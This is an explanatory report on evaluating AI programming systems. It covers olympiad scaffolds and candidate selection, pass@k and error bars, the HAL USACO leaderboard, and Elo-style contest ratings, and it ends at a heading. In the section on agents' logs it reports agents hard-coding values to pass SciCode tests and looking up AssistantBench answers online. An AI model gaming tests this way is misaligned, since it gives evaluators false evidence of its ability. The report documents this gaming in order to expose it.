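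OpenAI used all these steps at the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming. The system competed during the contest under the same limits as the humans, ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. The scaffold split each problem into subtasks, and the model wrote separate candidates for each. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives the number as 10,000 per subtask in one passage and 10,000 per problem in another, which could be several times fewer. The scaffold clustered the candidates by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. It ranked the clusters using test results and a learned scoring function, then submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest.

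| How OpenAI chose o1-ioi's submissions | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| 50 per problem, at random | 156 |
| 50 per problem, by the selection method | 213 |
| 10,000 per problem, no selection | 362.14 |

The gold threshold was about 360 points. With 213, o1-ioi finished around the middle of the field, although it had written programs that would have earned a gold medal. A headline reporting 362 points without the number of submissions would be misleading.

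OpenAI later ran its newer o3 model on the same problems with a much simpler method, and it scored 395.64. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and the scaffold submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow brute-force program and check its fast program's answers against it, so the model did part of the checking that o1-ioi had left to the scaffold. The comparison can't show how much this checking helped, because OpenAI changed the model, its training and the sampling method at the same time.

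Samadi and colleagues applied a similar approach to an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Their scaffold, GenCluster, had the model write 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks of IOI 2025, or 195,000 in all. It then grouped the programs into clusters and entered one from each cluster in a tournament. Each entry had ten matches against randomly chosen opponents, and in each match the model read both programs and picked the one it judged better. The scaffold then submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins.

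| Selection from the same 195,000 programs | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program represents each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, program with longest reasoning represents each cluster | 446.75 |

The gold threshold was 438.3, so the choice of method determined whether the system missed gold or narrowly won it. However, the top score comes from a single run, and another run could easily have scored nine points lower. Selecting programs by popularity worked poorly because most programs for hard problems are wrong, and many can share the same mistake. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, much as OpenAI had done with o3, did worse than chance here and helped only when choosing within a cluster. A selection rule that works for one model therefore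 needs to be retested on another.

The tournament and the writing of the programs each used about 7.3 billion tokens. The tournament also missed many points that the candidates could have earned. Raising the number of candidates from 50 to 5,000 per subtask lifted GenCluster's score from 332.27 to 446.75, but the score without a submission limit rose faster. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) also found, with another selection method, that the gap between having a correct answer and choosing it widens as a model writes more candidates.

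Choosing among several attempts can make a system perform worse than it would with a single attempt. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models 100 AtCoder problems. They also tried different selection rules on the same saved programs, which separates the effect of the rule from the quality of the programs.

| Set-up | Accepted out of 500 |
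|---|---|
| One answer | 419 |
| Two candidates, keep the one that passes more samples | 450 |
| Three candidates, the model picks one | 376 |
| Same three, but submit the first usable program if the model fails to pick | 437 |
| Same three, keep the one that passes most samples | 453 |

In the third row, a model sometimes failed to make a valid choice among its three programs, and the scaffold then submitted nothing. A simple fallback rule recovers 61 solutions at no cost. Without it, extra attempts appear to lower the score. Choosing a program by comparing results on the sample tests worked better than asking the model to choose, and was 12–49% cheaper, depending on the model.

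An agent can also get help from a second model. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to judge programs and find inputs that break them. They then had gpt-oss-120b revise its solutions to the IOI 2026 problems, with 50 submissions each. Its expected score was 334.6 with feedback from the online judge and 385.46 with feedback from Arbiter. Only the second score was above the gold threshold of 361.12, so a report that gpt-oss-120b "won gold" would be incomplete without mentioning Arbiter's feedback.

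### NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IOI

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues beat the best human score with a system that relied less on generating many candidates and more on feedback. Its scaffold, GenCorrect, worked on each problem in five rounds.

1. The model wrote 200 candidate programs from the full problem statement and chose for itself which subtask to aim at.

2. The scaffold discarded programs that didn't compile and picked ten with very different code. After the first pick, it repeatedly added the program whose nearest match among the earlier picks was least similar to it. For example, a program that is 90% similar to one pick and 20% similar to another has a distance of 0.1 from its nearest match. One that is 50% and 40% similar has a distance of 0.5, so the scaffold takes it first.

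3. The scaffold submitted the ten programs and received their scores on each subtask.

4. It showed the model the best score so far on every subtask, together with several earlier programs. The model chose a subtask that still had points to gain and wrote 200 new candidates. Steps 2 to 4 continued through the fourth round.

5. In the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 candidates. The scaffold ran them on 100 generated inputs, ranked them with a scoring script that the model had written, and submitted the top ten.

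That makes 4 × 200 + 1,000 = 1,800 candidates and 5 × 10 = 50 submissions per problem. Over six problems, the model wrote 10,800 programs, about one-eighteenth of GenCluster's total.

The researchers also stored the numbers inside the model at lower precision, which reduced its single-attempt score on the IOI 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let each processor produce 3.7 times as much text. This would be a bad trade for a system that gets one attempt, but the researchers judged it worthwhile for one that has to write 1,800 candidate programs per problem in limited time.

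The system ran during the two five-hour sessions, before the problems were public. It had no internet access, could run code locally and could submit once a minute, as the rules allowed. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant.

After the contest, Ficek and colleagues repeated the test five times with the standard version of GenCorrect, which writes 200 candidates in every round. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. The live result is inside that range, so it isn't evidence that the larger final round helped. All five runs were far above the gold threshold, but the lowest would have finished about three points behind the best human, so the first place is less certain than the gold medal.

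Both the scaffold and the training contributed to the result. Before the live run, the team tested two specially trained models, Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) and Ultra-CC (550 billion), on the IOI 2025 problems.

| IOI 2025 points out of 600 | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Before special training, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After training, one attempt | 291 | 304 |
| After training, with GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

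For the small model, training added almost as much as the scaffold. It raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, with one attempt per problem, from 17.6% to 71.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from imitating worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and reinforcement learning added only the last percentage point. Without training, the best of the small model's 200 attempts earned 272 IOI points, fewer than a single attempt after training. The large model was already strong, and most of its improvement came from GenCorrect.

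For the live run, the team retrained the large model on solutions by GLM-5.2, another strong open model, because this produced better results on IOI 2025. The team had used the IOI 2025 problems to make choices like this one, so they were no longer a fair test of the final system, but the 2026 problems were, since nobody on the team could have seen them.

Ficek and colleagues describe the live result as unofficial and unsupervised, meaning that NVIDIA's system was not an IOI contestant and no IOI official watched the run. They also warn against reading it as a contest between equals. The comparison is fair in time, submissions and internet access, but not in computing resources. The system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, or at most 7,600 GPU-hours over ten hours.

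### What to report

Yang, Li and colleagues write what an evaluation measures as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), the expected success rate of a model M that uses its attempts according to a protocol π. D is the set of tasks, I is the information the model can see, E is the environment it works in, H is the scaffold (which they call the harness) and B is the budget. Changing any of these can change the score, so a report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the run.

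| Condition | What to state | In the IOI 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version, extra training, numerical precision | Ultra-CC, trained on GLM-5.2's solutions, reduced precision |
| Information | retrieved texts, internet access, human hints | problem statement and the system's earlier programs, no internet |
| Tools | what the system can run, and how often | local code execution |
| Candidates | number per problem, maximum length | 1,800 per problem |
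| Feedback | what the system learns after an attempt, and from whom | score on each subtask after every ten submissions |
| Selection | the rule, and what happens if it fails | dissimilar code in rounds 1–4, generated tests in round 5 |
| Submissions | the limit, and which ones count | 50 per problem, best score for each subtask |
| Time and computing | hours, hardware, tokens, cost | two five-hour sessions, up to 760 GPUs |
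| Repetition | number of runs and their spread | one live run, five later runs from 495.0 to 545.8 |
| Oversight | who ran the test, and when the problems became public | NVIDIA, unsupervised, before publication |

Limits on submissions need exact wording. Yang, Liu and colleagues allowed their system up to 50 rounds per subtask at IOI 2025, whereas the IOI allows 50 submissions per problem. If each round ended with one submission, a problem with six subtasks could take 300 submissions. They also report that the system solved 10 of the 12 ICPC 2025 problems using up to 1,000 candidate solutions for each, eight of them within 100 submissions. Rejected submissions add penalty time at the ICPC, so the number of problems solved isn't enough to rank the system against teams that solved the same number.

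A report should also state when the AI worked under stricter conditions than the humans. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI system with human IOI contestants in a table. The humans could learn from their subtask results and resubmit, while the AI system gave one answer and received no feedback. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 100, but the humans had many more chances to improve theirs.

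A budget should cover every call to a model, including those that compare or criticise programs. The results should also include what the system actually used, since it may stop well before its limit and scores alone don't show cost. In Yang, Li and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of the 100 AtCoder problems with one answer each, at an average cost of 1.3 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, which has much higher prices per token, solved 93 with one answer each at 2.8 cents. DeepSeek came second, with 96, when it wrote three candidates and chose among them, but this was the most expensive of the three set-ups at 7.7 cents.

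Evaluators who can afford it should run both the bare model with one attempt and the full system on the same problems, to show what the scaffold added. When comparing models, they should give each the same scaffold, tools and budget. If each available scaffold was built for a particular model, as Codex CLI and Claude Code were, the fairest solution is to run every model in both scaffolds and publish all the results.

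## Pass rates, error bars and leaderboards

A model that writes ten programs for one problem often gets mixed verdicts. An evaluator has to combine these into one score for the problem, average the scores across all problems, and estimate how much luck could have changed the result.

### From repeated samples to pass@k

Suppose the judge accepts 2 of the 10 programs. Pass@1, the chance that a single program is accepted, is 2/10 = 20%. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five programs drawn at random from the ten is accepted. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A draw fails only if all five programs come from the eight rejected ones, which happens in C(8, 5) = 56 draws. The other 196 contain at least one accepted program, so pass@5 is 196/252, or about 78%.

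For n samples with c accepted, the same count gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Shi and colleagues used this formula, which they credit to the 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval. The formula is unbiased because any five of the ten programs are themselves a fair sample of five attempts. Putting the observed 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. That would be right if 20% were the model's true rate, but it is only an estimate. Underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it, so this method gives results that are too low on average.

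An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%, which corresponds to a pass@5 of 12% to 98%. Such estimates are informative only when averaged over many problems.

The evaluator has to apply the formula to each problem before averaging, and readers can't work out pass@5 from a published average pass@1. For example, if a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%. If it solves each problem half the time, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@5 is 97%.

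Pass@1 is the right figure when only one submission counts, or when the user can't tell a correct program from a wrong one. Pass@k fits a contest that allows k tries without penalty, if the tries are independent. It doesn't describe a system like NVIDIA's at the 2026 IOI, which used feedback on early submissions to write later ones. Pass@k also shows the score a perfect selection rule would get by choosing from k candidates, and real rules usually score lower.

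Neither pass@1 nor pass@k shows whether a system is dependable. If c of a model's n programs are accepted, the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all accepted is C(c, k)/C(n, k). With 8 of 10 accepted, pass@1 is 80% and pass@5 is 100%, but the chance that five picked at random are all accepted is 22%.

Partial credit raises a score above the pass rate most when there are few attempts. Suppose a problem gives 30 points for small inputs and 70 for large ones, and 8 of 10 programs pass the small inputs, while 2 of those 8 also pass the large ones. One submission earns 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 points on average, although pass@1 is 20%. Under the IOI's rule of keeping the best result for each subtask, five submissions earn an average of 30 + 0.78 × 70 = 84 points, close to the pass@5 of 78%.

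*sudo L7* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, calculates partial credit, but its leaderboard counts only full passes, averaged over three attempts at each task.

### How large the error is

A score on a limited set of problems estimates the rate at which the system would solve other problems of the same kind. The standard error, the estimate's typical distance from that true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of problems solved and N is the number of problems. For 69.7% on the 307 USACO problems, this is √(0.697 × 0.303/307) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side of the score, here roughly 65% to 75%, contains the true rate about 95% of the time. With the same solve rate on 12 problems, the number in the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the standard error would be 13 points.

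The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives an error of zero. For 12 solved out of 12, the evaluator can instead find the lowest true solve rate at which a perfect score is still plausible. A system with solve rate p solves all 12 with probability p¹², which equals 5% when p = 0.05^(1/12) = 0.78. A perfect score is compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a system that fails more than one in five such problems. For 11 out of 12, the lower limit on the solve rate is 66%.

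These calculations cover only chance variation in which problems came up and how the attempts went. Contamination, faulty hidden tests or an unrepresentative mix of divisions can also each shift a score by more than 2.6 points.

Repeating the run reduces only part of the error. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so its score can vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

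In an invented example, a system always solves 184 of the 307 problems, never solves 63, and solves each of the other 60 half the time. On average it solves 214, or 69.7%. The standard deviation from run to run is √(60 × 0.25) = 3.9 problems, or 1.3 percentage points. Averaging five runs reduces that to 0.6 points. But the total standard error falls only from 2.6 to 2.4 points, because most of it comes from the choice of problems, and every run uses the same 307.

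An evaluator who counted the five runs as 5 × 307 = 1,535 separate problems would get a standard error of 1.2 points, half the correct figure. Averaging the attempts at each problem first, and then measuring the spread across problems, corrects this. Statisticians call the method clustering. Underestimates of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

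### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's USACO table

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton University project that runs agents through shared software and publishes their scores, costs and logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. One of the nine is the set of 307 USACO problems. The table shows 11 of the 13 entries on the leaderboard's *USACO* page, and its last column is calculated from the others.

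| Model and reasoning setting | Solved | Score | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Medium | 214 | 69.7% | $64.13 | $0.30 |
| o4-mini High | 178 | 58.0% | $44.04 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 158 | 51.5% | $267.72 | $1.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 148 | 48.2% | $276.19 | $1.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 138 | 45.0% | $28.10 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 39.1% | $2.78 | $0.02 |
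| o4-mini Low | 95 | 30.9% | $21.14 | $0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 29.3% | $38.70 | $0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 27.0% | $1.46 | $0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 82 | 26.7% | $56.43 | $0.69 |
| GPT-4.1, general-purpose scaffold | 78 | 25.4% | $197.33 | $2.53 |

Every entry except the last uses the same scaffold, USACO Episodic + Semantic. It is based on Shi and colleagues' retrieval method and uses both of their libraries, the solved USACO problems ("episodic") and the textbook ("semantic"), so GPT-5's 69.7% is an open-book score. The most comparable earlier result is GPT-4's 12.5% in 2024 with both libraries, not its 8.7% without help.

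The shared scaffold makes the models easier to compare, and the last row shows how much the choice of scaffold matters. GPT-4.1 solved 138 problems with the shared scaffold but only 78 with HAL's general-purpose one, which cost seven times as much to run. The general-purpose scaffold let the model search the web, run Python and take up to 200 steps.

Each entry is a single run. Kapoor and colleagues say repeated runs were too expensive for most of their evaluations, so readers have to estimate the error bars themselves. GPT-5's lead of 11.7 points over o4-mini High is about three times its standard error of 3.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Claude Opus 4.1's lead of 3.3 points over GPT-4.1 is smaller than its standard error of 4.0 points.

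### Did more reasoning make Claude worse?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 90 problems without extended reasoning and 82 with it, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Both runs used the same problems, which allows a better test than separate sets would. With separate sets, the gap would have a standard error of 3.6 points and would mean very little.

A paired comparison goes problem by problem and sets aside those that both runs solved or both failed. This cancels much of the luck in the choice of problems, because a hard problem is hard for both runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting paired differences whenever an evaluator compares models. The next table shows three hypothetical ways the two runs could have scored 90 and 82.

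| Solved only without reasoning | Solved only with reasoning | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap at least this large if the settings are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.1 points | 4% |
| 20 | 12 | 1.8 points | 22% |
| 40 | 32 | 2.8 points | 41% |

The drop would probably be real in the first case, but it could easily be chance in the other two. A reader can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, but HAL also publishes a chart of the problems each agent solved, so the reader can count them.

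Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher and a lower reasoning setting 36 times across all their benchmarks, and the higher setting brought no improvement in 21 cases. They put this more strongly in their abstract, as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 cases include ties. A fair coin would also give 21 or more heads in 36 tosses about one time in five. The result is weak evidence that reasoning lowers accuracy, but a good reason not to assume that a higher setting always helps.

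The reasoning settings are also hard to compare. "High" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens for Claude, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean. Claude Opus 4.1 cost slightly less on "high" than without reasoning, so the setting can hardly have made it write much more. But moving o4-mini from low to high raised its score from 30.9% to 58.0%, far more than chance could explain.

### Comparing scores by cost

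Claude Opus 4.1 cost more than four times as much as GPT-5 and solved 66 fewer problems. Opus cost more because of its higher price per token. It wrote about 1.2 million tokens, compared with about 5.2 million for GPT-5, but a million output tokens cost $75 from Opus and $10 from GPT-5.

HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the entries on the cost frontier (also called the Pareto frontier), where no alternative is more accurate for the same money. The alternatives include mixtures of agents. For example, o4-mini High solved 58.0% of the problems for $44.04. Sending a random 67% of the problems to GPT-5 and the rest to DeepSeek V3 would also cost about $44 but solve 59.7% on average. o4-mini High is therefore not on the frontier, and *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, the leaderboard's page for the scaffold, marks only GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

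Kapoor and colleagues' paper puts o4-mini High on the frontier as well. Its accuracy figures match the website's, but it lists the DeepSeek V3 run at $12.08 instead of $2.78. At that price, the mixture that costs $44.04 solves only 57.9%, a tenth of a point less than o4-mini High, which is therefore on the frontier. The cost of DeepSeek R1 also differs, at $80.04 in the paper and $8.18 on the website.

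Neither source explains the difference, but prices do change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. A report should therefore give token counts and the date of the price list along with the dollar cost, so that readers can recalculate it.

Another approach is to make resource use part of the test. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced USACOArena, in which agents have a limited budget of credits and every decision uses up some of them. It has 48 problems from USACO's 2024–25 season, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

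### What the agents' logs revealed

A score also doesn't show how an agent got its answers. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the logs of four benchmarks for shortcuts and breakdowns. They checked samples of the flagged cases by hand and found that between 87% and 100% had been flagged correctly.

Some agents on AssistantBench, a test of web research, came across the benchmark's answers online. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, some wrote fixed values into their code to get past the tests. On a customer service benchmark, the official scaffold turned out to include examples from the test. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and had to discard them all.

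The logs also contained failures that had little to do with the model's ability. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. If an agent hits a rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can send, and stops without reporting an error, the evaluation records a wrong answer. On the USACO set, 15 such cases would lower the score by up to 4.9 points.

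USACO was not among the four benchmarks. Nobody has reported whether the general-purpose agent used its web search to look for USACO's published solutions, or how many of the 13 runs lost points to technical faults. Other researchers could check both by downloading the logs from HAL.

### Out-of-date entries

The USACO table mainly covers 2025, and its newest model is GPT-5, from August of that year. By November 2026, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team had announced on the site's front page that it had paused adding new models and was working on measuring reliability.

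That front page also gives different USACO results from the table. GPT-5 has 69.1% for $116.63, o4-mini High has 64.8% and o4-mini Low has 53.1%. GPT-5's score differs by two problems, which is well within ordinary variation between runs. o4-mini Low's differs by 68, far more than ordinary variation would produce, so something about the set-up or the scoring must have changed. On these figures, moving o4-mini from low to high adds 12 points instead of 27. HAL doesn't explain the differences, so anyone who quotes a score should say which page it came from and when they read it.

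The model behind a name on a leaderboard can change even if nobody edits the leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues found that the company Together AI had switched its "DeepSeek R1" service to a newer version of the model without changing the name, so two runs under that label may have tested different models.

Benchmark descriptions also go out of date. Inspect Evals' *USACO*, the documentation for another version of the benchmark, still says language models "currently" solve almost no gold or platinum problems and lists GPT-4o's 11.1% as a recent result. But HAL's 13 runs together solved 240 different problems, and the set has only 223 bronze and silver ones, so at least 17 were gold or platinum.

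### Choosing which results to publish

Selective reporting can make an ordinary system look excellent even when every reported number is true. Suppose a system has a 75% chance of solving each problem in a 12-problem contest. It will solve 11 or more in about 16% of runs. If its developer makes five runs and publishes only the best, the chance that the published score is at least 11 rises to 58%. Developers can inflate scores in the same way by trying several scaffolds or prompts and publishing the best result, or by reporting only the contests that went well.

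HAL's paper shows the best run for each combination of model and scaffold. This makes no difference for USACO, where each combination has one run, but it favours any agent with several runs. A better policy is to publish the average and the number of runs.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) sets a good example by giving standard errors in its results table, bolding every score within one standard error of the best, and flagging models whose published results the researchers couldn't fully reproduce. However, each score is the model's best across several scaffolds, so a model tested in more scaffolds had more chances at a high score.

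A leaderboard puts all its entries in one column, which makes it harder to notice that they were tested under different conditions. *sudo L7* runs Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and some others in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Its ranking is useful for choosing a product, but not for comparing the models themselves.

Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard for olympiad problems, avoids this by running every model in OpenCode. An older set-up let agents check their scores during the attempt. Vals AI moved the results from that set-up to a separate board when it replaced it.

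### When the best systems reach 100%

Vals AI's leaderboard covers 18 problems, six from each of three years of the IOI. Models submit one final program per problem and get credit for each subtask they solve. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both had 100%, so the benchmark is saturated for these two and can't show how much harder the problems could get before either failed. Full marks on 18 problems are compatible with a true rate of 85%, by the same calculation as for 12 out of 12.

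Small gaps just below the top look more important than they are. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.89% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.06%. With a maximum of 1,800 points, that is a difference of 33 points, which could be a single subtask.

A benchmark can also be saturated well below 100% if its grading is faulty. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after the HAL team checked its answers by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. An evaluator should therefore read some of the failures before concluding that the remaining problems are too hard.

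Cost can still distinguish systems with nearly equal scores. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.26 per test (presumably one olympiad problem), compared with $5.31 for Gemini 4 Argon and $6.50 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $12.89 and scored 45.00%. On 13 of the 18 problems, it used its entire 128,000-token output limit on reasoning before writing any code, and the scaffold had to prompt it to continue.

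## Estimating a contest rating

A pass rate depends heavily on which problems the evaluator picked. A contest rating is meant to correct for this by comparing the model with people who faced the same problems. On Codeforces, according to Baggio and colleagues, a rating of 1600 puts a person in the top 11% of active contestants, 2400 in the top 1%, and 2700 in roughly the top 0.1%. Researchers usually estimate a model's rating from its results on past contests, and their choices in doing so can change the estimate by hundreds of points.

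### From a place to a rating

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the difference between two ratings into a probability. If A has rating a and B has rating b, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

To rate a model from one contest, the evaluator inserts it into the final standings and counts the humans who finished ahead of it. The estimate is the rating r at which the expected number of humans ahead equals that count. The expected number is the sum of each human's chance of beating the model, so

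place − 1 = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − Rᵢ)/400)),

where Rᵢ is the rating of human i before the contest. The sum falls steadily as r rises, so a computer can find r by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

Suppose the model comes second in a contest with four humans rated 2000, 1800, 1600 and 1400. One human finishes ahead of it, so its estimated rating is the one at which the four humans' chances of beating it add up to 1. That rating is about 1958.

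| Human's rating | Chance of beating a model rated 1958 | Chance of beating a model rated 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 1800 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 1600 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 1400 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Expected number ahead | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Some papers print the formula with the place on the left instead of the place minus one. Second place then requires a sum of 2, and the model's rating drops to 1700. Codeforces' founder made the same mistake in the first English version of *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015). The page's history shows that he changed the expected place to the sum plus one six days later.

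In a large field, the slip usually matters little. For a model in the middle of 1,000 people of its own strength, one place changes the rating by about 0.7 points. The slip matters much more near the top. If all the humans are rated far below the model, each human's chance of beating it falls tenfold for every 400 points the model gains. For a model in second place, the slip doubles the sum from 1 to 2, which lowers the rating by 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. The rating drops by about 17 points for 11th place and less than 2 for 101st.

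A model that beats everyone has no finite rating under the correct rule, because the humans' chances of beating it would have to add up to zero, and every human has some chance against a model of any rating. First place therefore supports only a lower limit. In the four-person contest, a model rated 1750 would beat all four people about 5% of the time if the four comparisons were independent, so the winner's rating is probably above 1750. The slip hides this problem by giving first place a finite rating of 1958.

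### CodeElo and the official judge

Qwen's *CodeElo* benchmark applies this method to language models. A bot submits each model's programs to Codeforces, which judges them with its official hidden tests and checkers. CodeElo then compares the model with the contest's human participants and reports a rating and a percentile. Using the official tests avoids weak home-made tests that let incorrect programs pass, but it requires access to Codeforces. Qwen has published the code for the rating calculation, but only verified users can access its submission system.

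The result is an estimate from separate contests, and it behaves differently from the rating on a person's Codeforces account. After a contest, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that matches it, and moves the account's rating halfway there. Suppose an account rated 1700 is expected to come third in the four-person contest and comes second. The geometric mean is √(3 × 2) = 2.45, which corresponds to a rating of about 1836, so the account rises to 1768 (before a small correction for inflation). The one-contest estimate for the same result is 1958. Large swings between single-contest estimates are therefore normal, and a person's public rating smooths out most of them.

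### What moved the ratings in "When Elo Lies"

DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model and later reported 1530 for the same version. Zheng, Dong and colleagues cite this gap in *When Elo Lies*, a study of how much a rating can change while the model stays the same. They collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025 and tested five models (DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini) on eight of them, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions.

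| What changed | Largest difference | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of accepted and rejected submissions | 394 points in one contest | Qwen3-235B |
| Division | 1,122 points between averages | DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Repeated run on the same contests | 349 points between averages | MiniMax-M2 |

**Submission order** matters because Codeforces penalises every rejected submission before the first accepted one. Each model wrote three, six or nine programs per problem. The researchers compared the best case, in which an accepted program is submitted first, with the worst case, in which all the rejected ones come before it. The 394-point difference is an extreme result. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three programs and 70 with nine.

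An evaluator can avoid this problem by submitting programs in the order the model wrote them and stopping at the first acceptance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the penalty over all possible orders. If k of N programs are correct, each wrong program has a 1/(k + 1) chance of coming before all the correct ones, so the expected number of rejections before the first acceptance is (N − k)/(k + 1). With three correct programs out of eight, that is 5/4 = 1.25 rejections, or a penalty of 62.5 points at 50 points per rejection.

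Their method is less strict about time. A human's score for a problem falls with every minute, but their model gets the full 500 points for an easy problem if all eight of its programs are correct, however long it took. In rounds that rank people by problems solved and then by penalty time, a model that solves everything is almost certain to come first.

**Repeated runs** gave much more consistent ratings for some models than for others. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs of the same eight contests, while Kimi K2's three averages were within 29 points of one another. In one Div. 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1348 points, enough to move an eight-contest average by 169.

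**The choice of division** had the largest effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Div. 2 (2242 in one contest and 1898 in the other) and 948 in Div. 4, the easiest division. With only two contests per division, luck could explain part of the gap. Zheng, Dong and colleagues attribute the differences between divisions to problem difficulty, but the way they calculated the ratings probably contributed too.

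The study doesn't include DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell from it which factor caused the difference between the two published ratings. But it shows that ratings of the same unchanged model can differ by 500 points.

### Why a weak field seems to limit the rating

Presumably, beating weak opponents can't earn a high rating, and Wang, Lee and colleagues' results for 51 Codeforces rounds seem to support this. They tested two small NVIDIA models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both came first out of 22,234 in a Div. 4 round, but their rating for that round was 1503.

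The Elo formula can't produce that number. Even if every human in the round had a rating of zero, and even with the place itself on the left side of the equation, first place would give a rating of 400 × log₁₀ 22,233 = 1739. If every human had a rating of 1200, it would give about 2940. The formula gives first place a high rating in a large field because even very weak opponents should occasionally finish ahead.

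A limit on the computer's search for a matching rating would explain the low ratings. In Round 1011 (Div. 2), the 14B model came first and the 8B model 170th, but both got 2200. If all the contestants were equally rated, those places should give ratings almost 900 points apart. The apparent ceilings are also higher in divisions with higher rating limits. Div. 4 rounds count towards the ratings of people below 1400, and the two in the set gave 1503 and 1522. The nine Div. 3 rounds, which count for people below 1600, gave the 14B model between 1699 and 1733. The search probably stopped about 100 points above the highest-rated human in each round.

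The ratings in *When Elo Lies* may have the same limit. The paper describes a search with a maximum rating, and both Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 averaged exactly 1500.5 in Div. 4. If that was the ceiling, Kimi K2's 888-point drop from Div. 1 to Div. 4 is not evidence of how well it handles easy problems. The ceiling would also account for about 570 points of DeepSeek v3.1's 1,122-point drop from Div. 2 to Div. 4, but the rest would need another explanation.

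A weak field can't separate strong models. Among 20,000 people rated 1200, a model rated 3000 should have 0.6 people ahead of it on average, and one rated 3500 should have 0.04, so both will usually come first. A single mistake can also change a model's place a lot. In Round 1013 (Div. 3), the 14B model solved six problems and came 22nd, while the 8B model solved five and came 852nd.

### Swings between rounds

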